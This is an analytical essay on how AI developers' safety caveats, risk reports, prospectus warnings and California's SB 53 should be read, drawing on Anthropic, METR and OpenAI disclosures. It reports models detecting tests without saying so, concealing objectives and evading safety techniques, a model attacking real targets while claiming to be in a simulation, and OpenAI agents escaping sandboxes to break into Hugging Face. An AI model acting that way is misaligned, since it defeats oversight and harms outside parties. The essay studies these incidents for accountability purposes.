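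Small edits can matter more than the rating. In one version of the Mythos Preview report, Anthropic says it has "an achievable path to significant improvement" for at least the alignment failures it has identified. In another, it says it has an achievable path to keeping risks low. The second claim is much more reassuring because it also covers failures that nobody has found yet. Both versions give the same rating, and a similarity score would barely reflect the difference.

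The most useful caveat in the Mythos Preview report was about Anthropic's own practices rather than the model. The company admitted to errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security, and wrote that this standard of rigor "would be insufficient for more capable future models". That summer it began to disclose that misconfigured tests had let Claude models into real systems. Readers could learn of a principal risk from this caveat, but not from the words "very low".

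### Does the model know that it is being tested?

If a model detects that it is being tested, it may behave better than it would in real use, which makes the test less reliable. Developers call this detection evaluation awareness. Anthropic acknowledged in June that Mythos 5's rates of evaluation awareness were "significant, and not always verbalized", meaning the model sometimes detected a test without mentioning it in its reasoning. The company also tried suppressing the internal signals associated with detecting a test.

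This caveat is specific to one model and comes with measurements. The August risk report lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe", which on its own could apply to almost any advanced model. The limitation still matters because much of Anthropic's argument depends on how prevalent evaluation awareness is.

In August Anthropic argued that severe, undetected misalignment throughout a model's behavior is "very unlikely". In Anthropic's view, its experience with earlier models and its tests of the current ones each made such misalignment unlikely. Its experiments with training processes designed to produce bad behavior and the way it had trained the current models each made it "somewhat unlikely".

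Four moderate reasons to think a model is aligned can add up to strong evidence, but only if they don't share a flaw. Suppose a reader starts with even odds that a model is misaligned, and each reason is three times as likely to hold if the model is aligned. If the reasons are independent, the odds that the model is aligned rise to 81 to 1, which leaves about a 1% chance of misalignment. But if one flaw could make all four hold for a misaligned model, together they are little stronger than one reason, and the chance of misalignment could be as high as 25%. Evaluation awareness is a plausible example, because if models behaved well whenever they noticed a test, the current test results would be misleading, and perhaps the company's experience with earlier models would be too.

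In its March review of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) had already doubted how far alignment tests could be trusted if the model recognized them. One of the summer's incidents then suggested a different problem, that a model may behave badly because it takes a real situation for a test. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 repeatedly said it was in a simulation while it attacked real targets, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. The usual caveat covers only models that behave well because they notice a test.

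### Caveats that led to stronger safeguards

In May 2025 Anthropic released two models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, with a single system card. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons. It therefore released Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, a stricter set of protections against misuse and theft, though it had not established that the model needed them. It did not apply the caveat or the stricter protections to Sonnet 4.

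The caveat was informative because Anthropic attached it only to Opus 4, when it could easily have attached it to both models. It also fit the evidence from a trial in the same document, in which people drew up plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those without Claude's help scored about 25% on average, those with Sonnet 4 about 42% and those with Opus 4 about 63%. The margins of error exceeded ten points, so the trial did not settle how dangerous Opus 4 was. Anthropic claimed only that it could no longer rule the danger out.

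OpenAI did something similar for cybersecurity in February 2026. It had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached its High threshold, but it applied the High safeguards because it could not rule that out. In August it used similar wording about whether Astra had reached the higher Critical threshold, and paused some of its work. A reader who had dismissed "cannot rule out" as OpenAI's usual phrase would have missed the change in threshold.

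Once a precaution becomes routine, the caveat behind it no longer distinguishes one model from another. By June 2026 Anthropic was using its Level 3 filters on all its recent frontier models, so readers learned little from their use on another. The caveat about new kinds of weapons was now the informative one. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not reached the threshold for such weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and added that without safeguards, the model could "significantly uplift" well-resourced attackers.

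That caveat is tailored to the model, specifies the danger and describes what has changed, so it easily meets the courts' first three criteria. It fits less well with the threshold, which Anthropic had revised a month earlier so that "significant" help to a capable team was no longer enough to cross it. Mythos 5 might not have crossed the old threshold either, but a reader told only that the model was below the threshold would not have known that the threshold had changed. Anthropic did act on its doubt by limiting Mythos 5 to vetted partners and blocking high-risk biology in the public version.

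Google DeepMind's caveats are harder to interpret. In its February 2026 model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the company reported that the model had reached an "alert threshold" for help with cyberattacks but not the capability threshold. It had reported the same result for Gemini 3 Pro, a less capable model. When Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold in 2025, Google DeepMind said it was speeding up its work on safeguards. When the company repeats the alert for later models, readers learn that the capability threshold is near, but not how near it is or what the company will do differently this time.

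Anthropic's August rating had even less effect on its own. The company raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", but Axios reported that it was not slowing development broadly. Anthropic did pause some training that summer, but in response to security incidents. It had not said in advance what additional measures the higher rating would require.

A safeguard can also fail after a company adopts it for good reasons. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that Anthropic disclosed a gap that had gone unnoticed for eleven months in one of its classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests. The company raised its estimate of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as a result. Anything it wrote in those months about how well its filters worked could have been honest but too optimistic. This is a reason to include caveats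 about the safeguards as well as the model.

### Why METR agreed that the risk was low

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, checked the August rating on METR's behalf. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

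METR's reason for agreeing matters more than the agreement. Suppose a carmaker and an inspector both call a car safe, but the inspector does so because it can't go faster than 20 miles an hour. Buyers couldn't rely on that approval when judging next year's faster car. Likewise, METR's agreement about the models of July 2026 is a poor guide to their successors.

Jurkovic and colleagues were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Their doubt concerns the likelihood ratio, which here is how much more likely a low rating is when the risk is low than when it is high. If Anthropic would rate the risk as low in 90% of cases when it is low and in 70% when it is high, the ratio is only about 1.3. A reader who initially saw a 20% chance that the risk was high should lower that only to about 16% after reading the rating.

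METR described its review as fairly lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication, which makes a favorable review less informative because readers might never see an unfavorable one. In this case, however, Anthropic allowed sharp criticism to appear without redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

In its February report, Anthropic argued that the risk of its models automating research in any field was "very low". METR (2026) wrote in May that it agreed, but that it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because its own tests had since found the model incapable in key fields, and because nobody had reported that the model had automated research in any field.

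Much of METR's criticism concerned a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. The sample was too small, the questions were too coarse, and earlier METR research had shown that well-calibrated answers to such surveys are hard to get. If 18% of the whole staff thought a model could do their job, there would still be about a 5% chance that all 15 employees in a random sample said it couldn't. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

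After Anthropic proposed changes to the February report, METR updated its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* but still found that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion.

### How fast was Anthropic's research speeding up?

In June, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5's abilities were on the "expected trendline" and well below those of the company's engineers. By August, models scored so close to the maximum on Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability that the tests could hardly measure further improvement. Anthropic rated the catastrophic risk from automated research as low.

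METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed in November that this risk had been low in July. But METR thought it "plausible" that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold by then, and found that the August report had understated how much AI was speeding up research.

METR had much better access this time, including a private version of the report and a lot of internal data. On the same day, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI's help with the research.

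Anthropic's July version of the threshold also requires a doubling, but against different baselines. An estimate of about two is therefore so close to the threshold that small differences in method could determine whether the models had crossed it. Five days later, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold but stressed that it was not relying on its observations of current models.

The August rating could have been right even if the account of acceleration was wrong, since a company can be speeding up quickly while its models are still too weak to cause a catastrophe. But readers care about the speed mainly because it indicates how long a "low" rating will last. If abilities improve twice as fast, a safety margin that would have lasted a year lasts six months, which is also the longest gap Anthropic's policy allows between reports.

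### What do redactions do to a caveat?

Anthropic says it redacts its risk reports because some details could help people misuse the models and others are commercially sensitive. The first reason is strong when the detail concerns how to get around a safeguard. METR has usually seen more than the public. According to its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR received both redacted and unredacted drafts of the 2025 pilot report. For the Opus 4.6 report, it received five passages that the public version left out.

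A public caveat can reassure even careful readers too much when relevant evidence is withheld. In October, examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of its August report led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good security reasons for withholding the examples, but it could have summarized what they implied about its monitoring without describing them.

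In November, METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a serious reason if AI progress is already too fast, but the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead. The reason applies most strongly to the evidence readers most need, because competitors would most like to copy the methods that speed up research the most.

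METR partly made up for the missing evidence by listing which important evidence it could discuss and which it couldn't. It also said that much of the undisclosed evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organizations were very uncertain about it. Readers therefore know that METR's estimate depends partly on judgment, although they can't make that judgment themselves.

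*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too imprecise to verify or disprove, which makes them a poor basis for safety standards. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, wants outside investigators to publish as much evidence as they can, so that readers have to trust only their honesty and not their judgment on hard scientific questions. She accepts that some redactions are unavoidable. Publishing more evidence would also let others judge the investigators, who might otherwise be too friendly to the companies that give them access.

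### What candor costs a company

Companies can fairly complain that publishing caveats exposes them to criticism, while a competitor that publishes no risk report gives journalists much less to write about. METR could criticize Anthropic's survey only because Anthropic had reported it, and the public learned of the classifier gap because the company disclosed it. Mowshowitz, who is often critical of Anthropic, credited it for the candor of the August report, but the Axios headline was about rising risks.

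Readers seldom know enough to hold that silence against the competitor, and news stories tend to cover what a company has admitted. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a reply to a critic that something would be wrong if companies of Anthropic's size weren't "harshly criticized basically every day" (reprinted in full in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). He also argued that the company's safety measures, such as its biological safeguards, had cost it far more than critics acknowledged.

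If candor mainly brings bad publicity, companies will learn to disclose less. Readers can avoid encouraging this by comparing a company's admissions with what its competitors have disclosed about the same danger, rather than with a competitor's silence. It also helps when the same reviewer assesses several companies at once. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers a trial assessment of the risks from AI agents inside the companies' own operations, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR reported that the companies had made no redactions important to its conclusions beyond those it noted.

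The deeper access also let METR drop caveats. In its June progress report, METR (2026) said it had been able to put a bound on the risk without the ones its earlier projects had needed. Some of the uncertainty in those earlier reviews had come from limits on what companies let METR see, and companies could remove it by granting more access, without any advance in the science of testing.

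## Does a company warn investors differently from the public?

Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus about many of the dangers it describes in its safety documents, usually in less detail. But in an amendment to the prospectus of November 10, 2026, it disclosed that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which it had not yet reported on its safety pages.

### Why a prospectus contains so many warnings

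A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first file a registration statement with the SEC, including a prospectus. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26. If a registration statement contains a material misstatement or a misleading omission, people who bought the shares can sue under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933. They don't have to show the company meant to deceive them, or even that it was careless. Directors and underwriters can escape liability by proving they investigated properly, but the company generally can't.

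The 1995 safe harbor doesn't cover initial offerings, so a company that goes public depends heavily on its warnings for legal protection. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. If its shares fell 25% below the offer price because of a danger it had wrongly left out, buyers could claim roughly $20 billion. An unnecessary warning would have taken a few hours of lawyers' time. The company therefore has good reason to mention every danger its lawyers can think of, however unlikely.

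The same rule makes it risky to get a fact wrong. Anthropic runs little risk of a lawsuit by writing that a model "could" misbehave, but if it writes that something has happened, or that it has reached a conclusion, the statement has to be true. Readers of a prospectus should therefore pay most attention to what the company reports as fact.

### What Anthropic told investors

The risk factors in Anthropic's IPO filing run to 69,800 words, about 30% of the filing, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026). That is more than six times the average length S&P Global found in annual reports.

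The warning that attracted the most attention was about human extinction. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes it at length. Anthropic wrote that "concerns have been raised both within our organization" and by outsiders that advanced AI without appropriate safeguards could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The sentence includes no probability and doesn't mention a specific model. Any frontier AI developer could have written it, except for the admission that some of the people who raised concerns work at Anthropic.

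Anthropic was more specific about its own operations. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a warning that the company's models write a growing share of its code and increasingly perform its research, "including our safety research". A misaligned model could undermine that work or introduce vulnerabilities into the training of later models. Anthropic added that its models had become better at evading some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". These warnings explain how the harm could happen, and few companies outside AI could truthfully copy them.

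Some of the other specific warnings were about business. Anthropic told investors that its legal fight with the Pentagon, which had labeled the company a supply-chain risk, could cause "significant reputational harm" however the case ended. It also warned that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The insurance warning gives some idea of how large the harm could be, but not how likely it is.

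### Which documents admit more?

Anthropic wrote in the prospectus that its most capable models "have demonstrated" abilities that could give "meaningful assistance" to people who want chemical, biological or other dangerous weapons. Its June system card was much more specific, and in it Anthropic hesitantly judged that Mythos 5 was below the threshold for new kinds of weapons. The prospectus is blunter, and an investor could understand the admission without knowing how Anthropic defines its thresholds.

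The August risk report is clearly more informative about safeguards than the prospectus. In the prospectus, Anthropic conceded that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented". This avoids presenting a past event as hypothetical, but it is as uninformative as Facebook's remark about hacking and phishing. In the risk report, Anthropic disclosed the eleven-month gap in one of its filters and raised a risk estimate because of it.

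Anthropic's prospectus, however, gives a stronger sense than its safety policy that people could lose track of what the company's AI is doing despite safeguards. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the two documents on this point. In the prospectus, Anthropic warned that it "may lose visibility across certain processes" as Claude speeds up its work, to the point where no group of people could easily understand or control them. The policy is more specific about the remedy. It includes a plan called "eyes on everything", under which Anthropic would record its critical AI development work and use AI to look for threats from insiders, both human and artificial.

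The documents differ partly because they have different purposes. Anthropic wrote its February risk report to evaluate "the degree to which Anthropic's AI systems pose catastrophic risk", so it had to discuss evidence and reach a judgment. A risk factor in a prospectus only has to identify something that could hurt investors. The risk report is the better starting point for someone who wants to know how dangerous the models are, though the prospectus may contain facts the report lacks.

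### How one paragraph changed in fifteen days

The clearest example of such a fact is in a paragraph about the speed of Anthropic's research. Zinner compared the three versions the company filed between October 26 and November 10.

In the first version, Anthropic warned that it "may not identify a significant acceleration" in its development until afterward. On November 2, it added that this had already happened. The addition turned a hypothetical warning into an admission, the kind of change that Google's parent company and Facebook allegedly failed to make.

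The November 2 amendment also added a warning about the safety policy. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quotes Anthropic's statement that "we may imminently meet" the policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. The word "imminently" made this a warning about the near future, even though "may" is normally a weak word. The warning proved correct eight days later.

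On November 10, Anthropic wrote that it had determined it met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and how fast it was progressing overall, not on what it had observed from current models. It also deleted a line saying it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

The determination was informative because Anthropic probably would not have published it if it expected research to continue at the old pace. It concerned a threshold the company had defined in advance, and it replaced a weaker statement from the week before. It may also have been a response to outside evidence. On November 5, METR had estimated that progress had roughly doubled in pace, as Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Once that estimate was public, Anthropic could have faced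 a claim that it was misleading investors if it had left the paragraph unchanged.

Anthropic's determination is still meaningful even though it relies on expectations. Its policy says the threshold applies if the company will "observe or expect" the required acceleration. Zinner argues persuasively that a company that waited for test scores to show the acceleration could adopt its precautions too late, because the research behind those scores would already be finished.

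The August risk report had been less helpful. In it, Anthropic said that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration of "less than a factor of 2". According to Zinner, METR calculated that the figures in the private version implied a factor of 1.97. If so, the public statement was true, but it would also have been true of a factor of 1.2, so readers could not tell that Anthropic might be almost at the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned toward thinking the company had not crossed it by July.

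The November determination also didn't specify which future models Anthropic had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. METR had seen some of the company's forecasts but couldn't share them because of Anthropic's redactions. The company said only that it was "evaluating the implications" and would publish more reports, so investors learned that it had met a safety threshold but not what it would do differently.

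The day before the amendment, Anthropic had written in the Mythos 5.2 system card that it didn't consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible, because one is about a single model and the other is about the company's overall progress. But someone who read only the system card could easily have concluded that Anthropic was still below the threshold. On November 12, Zinner reported finding no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Securities rules restrict publicity during an offering, which may be part of the reason, but a notice on the policy page would have helped the people who rely on it.

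### Did the warning cost Anthropic anything?

Investors may have taken the announcement as good news. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic's core business plan is to use AI to improve AI, and that the company will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. On that reading, faster research is a selling point as well as a danger. The announcement is therefore weaker evidence of candor than an admission that could only have hurt the share price.

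The offering went well. In *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which contained the determination, Anthropic estimated a price of $70 to $78 a share, but it eventually charged $83. The shares opened at $111.50 on Nasdaq on November 19 and fell to around $95 that afternoon. CBS News called it the largest initial public offering in history. These results don't show what investors thought of the determination, since they were also buying a share of the company's fast-growing sales.

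### Are the warnings admissions or legal protection?

Critics can fairly object that describing a danger in a risk factor doesn't commit Anthropic to reducing it. Mowshowitz complains that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and that it downplays both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety. He also considers most such filings repetitive boilerplate, though he thinks the parts that matter deserve attention.

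Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University, objects that Anthropic treats harms to other people mainly as risks to itself. The company even lists its own warnings about AI as a risk, because they "may be used against us in litigation". He wants it to publish a second document about the harm its products could do to other people. The request is reasonable because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which is legally required to balance shareholders' interests against those of people its conduct affects. His examples are less convincing because some, such as a Dutch fraud algorithm and a Polish doctor whose skills had eroded, don't seem to involve Claude.

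The opposite view is that a legal filing makes a company's warnings more serious. Before the prospectus came out, the news site The State of AI argued that existential risk had been "an unusually cheap thing for Anthropic to discuss" and that discussing it had helped the company distinguish itself from its competitors. Now its officers and directors would have to sign a document that investors could sue over.

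The article also shows that the signed version was much milder than what a senior Anthropic employee had written in September. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance above 10% within the decade and said the company did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence. By comparison, the signed version's phrase "concerns have been raised" sounds like a report of other people's opinions.

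Strict liability alone probably does not explain the mild wording, since a stronger warning would have protected Anthropic at least as well. Its lawyers had reason to mention every danger, but the company also had to sell shares, so its bankers had reason to make sure that no danger stood out. Together, these incentives would probably produce a long list of mild warnings, and much of the risk section fits that description.

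The argument that the filing is a rare admission depends on a few sentences about what Anthropic had already done or found: it had missed an acceleration, its models were doing its safety research, and it had met its threshold. A competitor could not have copied these sentences as standard wording unless they were also true of that company. Readers learned less from the more dramatic warning about extinction.

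The prospectus was also an imperfect guide to what Anthropic would do. Mowshowitz took it to mean that Anthropic would not slow down on its own, except for letting outside evaluators work inside the company. Eleven days after trading began, Anthropic announced the delay to its next model's training.

### Have other AI companies filed similar warnings?

SpaceX, which owns xAI, went public in June 2026 and raised $75 billion. Its best-known AI warnings concern offensive content and regulators, not catastrophes. PC Gamer's *SpaceX has listed Grok's 'spicy' mode as a risk* quotes SpaceX's warning that the "Spicy" Imagine Mode and "Unhinged" Voice Mode of xAI's chatbot Grok "present heightened risks", including that they might produce nonconsensual or exploitative images.

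This warning is specific, and SpaceX states it as a present fact. It is also odd, because the company designed the modes and could switch them off. Investors learned that SpaceX knew of the danger and had chosen to accept it.

SpaceX was also fairly direct about regulators. Satter, Wang and Dastin reported for Reuters that the company had disclosed active investigations by agencies around the world into social media or the use of AI. *SpaceX Listed Grok's 'Spicy' Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing* quotes its warning that misuse could cause it to lose access to some markets, "which has occurred in the past".

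SpaceX was apparently less open about xAI's internal problems. According to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions*, an investor group complained that SpaceX had left out a March post in which Elon Musk said that xAI was "being rebuilt from the foundations up" after staff departures. SpaceX did warn that integrating acquired businesses is "inherently complex, costly and time-consuming", but that is true of almost any acquisition, so the warning was a poor substitute for disclosing the problems at xAI.

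OpenAI's risk factors are not yet public because it filed its draft prospectus confidentially (CBS News, *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*). In September it ruled out going public in 2026 (The National, *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks*, 2026), and it now aims for the first half of 2027 (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*, 2026). Once the prospectus is public, readers can check which of Anthropic's warnings appear in it in nearly the same words.

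## Who can hold an AI company to its safety statements now?

Investors can sue over a misleading prospectus, but most of the public can't. Since January 1, 2026, a California law has let the state's Attorney General seek penalties when a large developer breaks its own safety framework or misleads people about catastrophic risk. The first public accusation under the law came within six weeks and depended on the meaning of one clause.

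### What California's law requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers companies that train models with more than 10^26 calculations. The law's main duties apply to large developers, which had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Each must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework that covers ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside testing and the company's own use of its models.

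The company decides what the framework promises. The law only requires it to describe how it "approaches" each subject, so "we use outside testers where appropriate" might be enough. If the company materially changes the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification, so it could weaken a rule and rely on the weaker version before publishing either.

SB 53 also bans developers from making any "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from their models, or about how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban applies to blog posts and interviews as well as official documents. But a risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model helping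 to make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. A false claim about a chatbot's effect on teenagers would fall outside the ban.

Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. An earlier version of the bill allowed $10 million, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. By comparison, Anthropic raised about $81 billion in its public offering. The penalty also applies only to large developers, so a smaller developer that misled the public would break the law but not face the fine.

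Employees who assess or manage the most serious risks have some protection if they report a violation to the Attorney General, and they can sue an employer that retaliates. These protections could matter a great deal for caveats, because outsiders can seldom tell whether a company's statement is consistent with what its staff know.

### Honest and reasonable mistakes

SB 53 does not punish false or misleading statements that a company made in good faith and that were "reasonable under the circumstances". The Assembly analysis lists this exception among the changes that narrowed the bill. The exception differs from the 1995 safe harbor in its requirements for what the company knew and whether it warned anyone.

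The safe harbor would probably protect the carmaker whose chief executive never read the lower internal estimate. California's exception probably wouldn't protect a similar statement about AI risk, because it isn't reasonable to ignore your own staff's estimate. Under the safe harbor, most appeals courts would also let an executive who believed the lower estimate rely on excellent warnings. California's exception wouldn't protect that executive, who wasn't acting in good faith.

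Unlike the safe harbor, the California exception also covers claims about the present. A developer that wrongly said its test environment was isolated could rely on the exception if engineers had checked carefully and missed an obscure flaw.

The exception doesn't require a warning. A specific caveat, unlike boilerplate, could still help a company by correcting a false impression that its statement would otherwise give or by showing that the company was careful. But a company that reasonably believes its model is safe can say so without naming anything that might prove it wrong, so the exception gives companies less reason to write informative caveats than the safe harbor does.

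California's standard is close to the SEC's old Rule 175, which also made judges examine the facts. The expense of doing so is less of a problem in California, because only the Attorney General can seek penalties under SB 53, whereas any shareholder could start a securities suit. But if the Attorney General isn't interested in a case, nobody else can bring it.

The exception applies only to statements. A large developer that breaks its framework has no equivalent defense, even if it honestly misread its own rule. It could be liable for the breach but not for a reasonable, good-faith statement that it had complied.

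### Did OpenAI break its framework in February 2026?

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on February 5. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) described it as the first model the company was treating as High in cybersecurity. Within days the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53. Nolan's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (2026) explains that the accusation concerned safeguards against a misaligned model, one that might deceive its developer, sabotage safety research or hide its abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required these safeguards for a model with High cyber capability, and that OpenAI did not appear to have them in place.

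OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It said the framework required the extra safeguards only when High cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability.

If the clause applies to any model with High cyber capability, OpenAI needed the safeguards, because it had chosen to treat the model as High. If the clause applies only to models that also have long-range autonomy, OpenAI needed them only if it misjudged the model's autonomy.

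Some independent evidence suggests that the clause was unclear. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the critique from April 2025, took the clause to mean that High cyber capability triggered misalignment safeguards when OpenAI used a model internally at large scale, but added "probably". A careful reader was unsure almost a year before anything depended on the answer. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, disagreed, writing after he read the documents that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me".

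Even if the clause was ambiguous, OpenAI had written it and had time to fix it. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported on December 10 that OpenAI was already planning as though each new model could reach High. OpenAI said its models were getting better at hacking partly because they could work autonomously for longer. It could have clarified the clause in the next eight weeks. Instead, it explained its interpretation in the system card of the first model to which the clause might apply.

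SB 53 doesn't clearly forbid this. OpenAI had to publish and justify a revised framework within 30 days only if the explanation materially changed the framework rather than just clarifying it. A company that can call such an explanation a clarification can, in effect, amend its framework without publishing a revision or justifying it.

OpenAI's position has a weakness even if its reading of the clause is right. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* listed long-range autonomy among the abilities for which the company was still developing tests. In February, OpenAI still had no definitive way to measure autonomy, so it relied on substitute tests and its experts' judgment to conclude that GPT-5.3-Codex "did not demonstrate" the ability. Yet it had treated the same model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that level out.

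OpenAI thus treated uncertainty about hacking, but not about autonomy, as a reason to apply safeguards. It probably could not have ruled out long-range autonomy if it had tried. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led public benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. In the system card, OpenAI also credited the new model with "sustained, coherent progress across long horizons", though this may fall short of what OpenAI means by long-range autonomy.

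The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. If it brought a case, the ambiguity would help OpenAI more against a charge of making misleading statements than against a charge of breaking the framework. The company could say that it reasonably believed its own interpretation, which might excuse what it told the public. But a court deciding whether OpenAI had complied would have to settle what the clause meant.

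### The missing risk tiers

The next accusation involved less interpretation. In May, OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework, the document it wrote to meet the legal requirements. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that OpenAI committed in it to assess each new model and assign it a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories: cyber offense, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Each tier has its own safeguards.

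OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. None of their system cards gave a tier. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 at least three times.

OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, and the newer document as an explanation of how its practices fit particular regulations. The system cards contained results under the Preparedness Framework, including Astra's Critical rating for cybersecurity. But according to the Midas Project, that framework doesn't assess loss of control, so those results couldn't replace the missing tier.

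OpenAI might have assigned the tiers privately. That would answer the charge that it ignored its framework, but SB 53 also requires a large developer to publish summaries of its assessments under the framework, including the results, when it releases a model. On the published facts, this accusation looks stronger than the one about GPT-5.3-Codex, because anyone can check whether a system card contains a tier.

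The possible fine is hard to calculate because SB 53 doesn't define what counts as one violation. Three releases without tiers might count as three violations, with a maximum fine of $3 million. If each missing tier counted separately, there would be twelve violations, with a maximum of $12 million. A company of OpenAI's size would worry more about the lawsuit itself than about either fine.

### What California says was misleading

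OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but the break-in did not trigger SB 53's disclosure or enforcement rules, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Most of the incidents that developers must report under the law involve death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale, and the Assembly analysis shows that legislators had narrowed some categories to cases of actual harm. OpenAI disclosed the break-in anyway, and in August it asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation.

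Attorney General Rob Bonta could use other laws because SB 53 leaves existing remedies in place. His office opened a formal investigation in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena in late September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued on November 16. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition law, which covers deceptive business practices, and its public nuisance law. Neither requires the state to show a risk of 50 deaths.

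Bonta alleges that several of OpenAI's assurances misled its customers and the public. He says the company told people that it built appropriate safeguards into its products throughout development and monitored its models robustly. He says it also told them that it ran experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight, in sandboxes (closed-off computer environments) strong enough to prevent a model from breaking out and causing damage.

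According to the complaint, OpenAI spent weeks before the attack ignoring or missing signs that its agents were getting out of the test environment and misusing other companies' resources. It learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days after the attack. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

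OpenAI disputes the basis of the suit. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the state was singling out the company for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He also said that OpenAI's steps since July included publishing technical and independent reports and strengthening its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). These steps are more relevant to whether a court should order further changes than to whether OpenAI's earlier assurances were true.

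The alleged assurances differ in how easily a court could test them. "Robust" monitoring is close to the puffery that judges excused in the Funko case. "Constant oversight" is a claim about what people were doing, which the state could check against the monitoring records. The claim about sandboxes is even easier to check. In August, state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI that the company had failed to confirm that its test environment was "secure and isolated," and that the environment was not (Iowa Attorney General, 2026).

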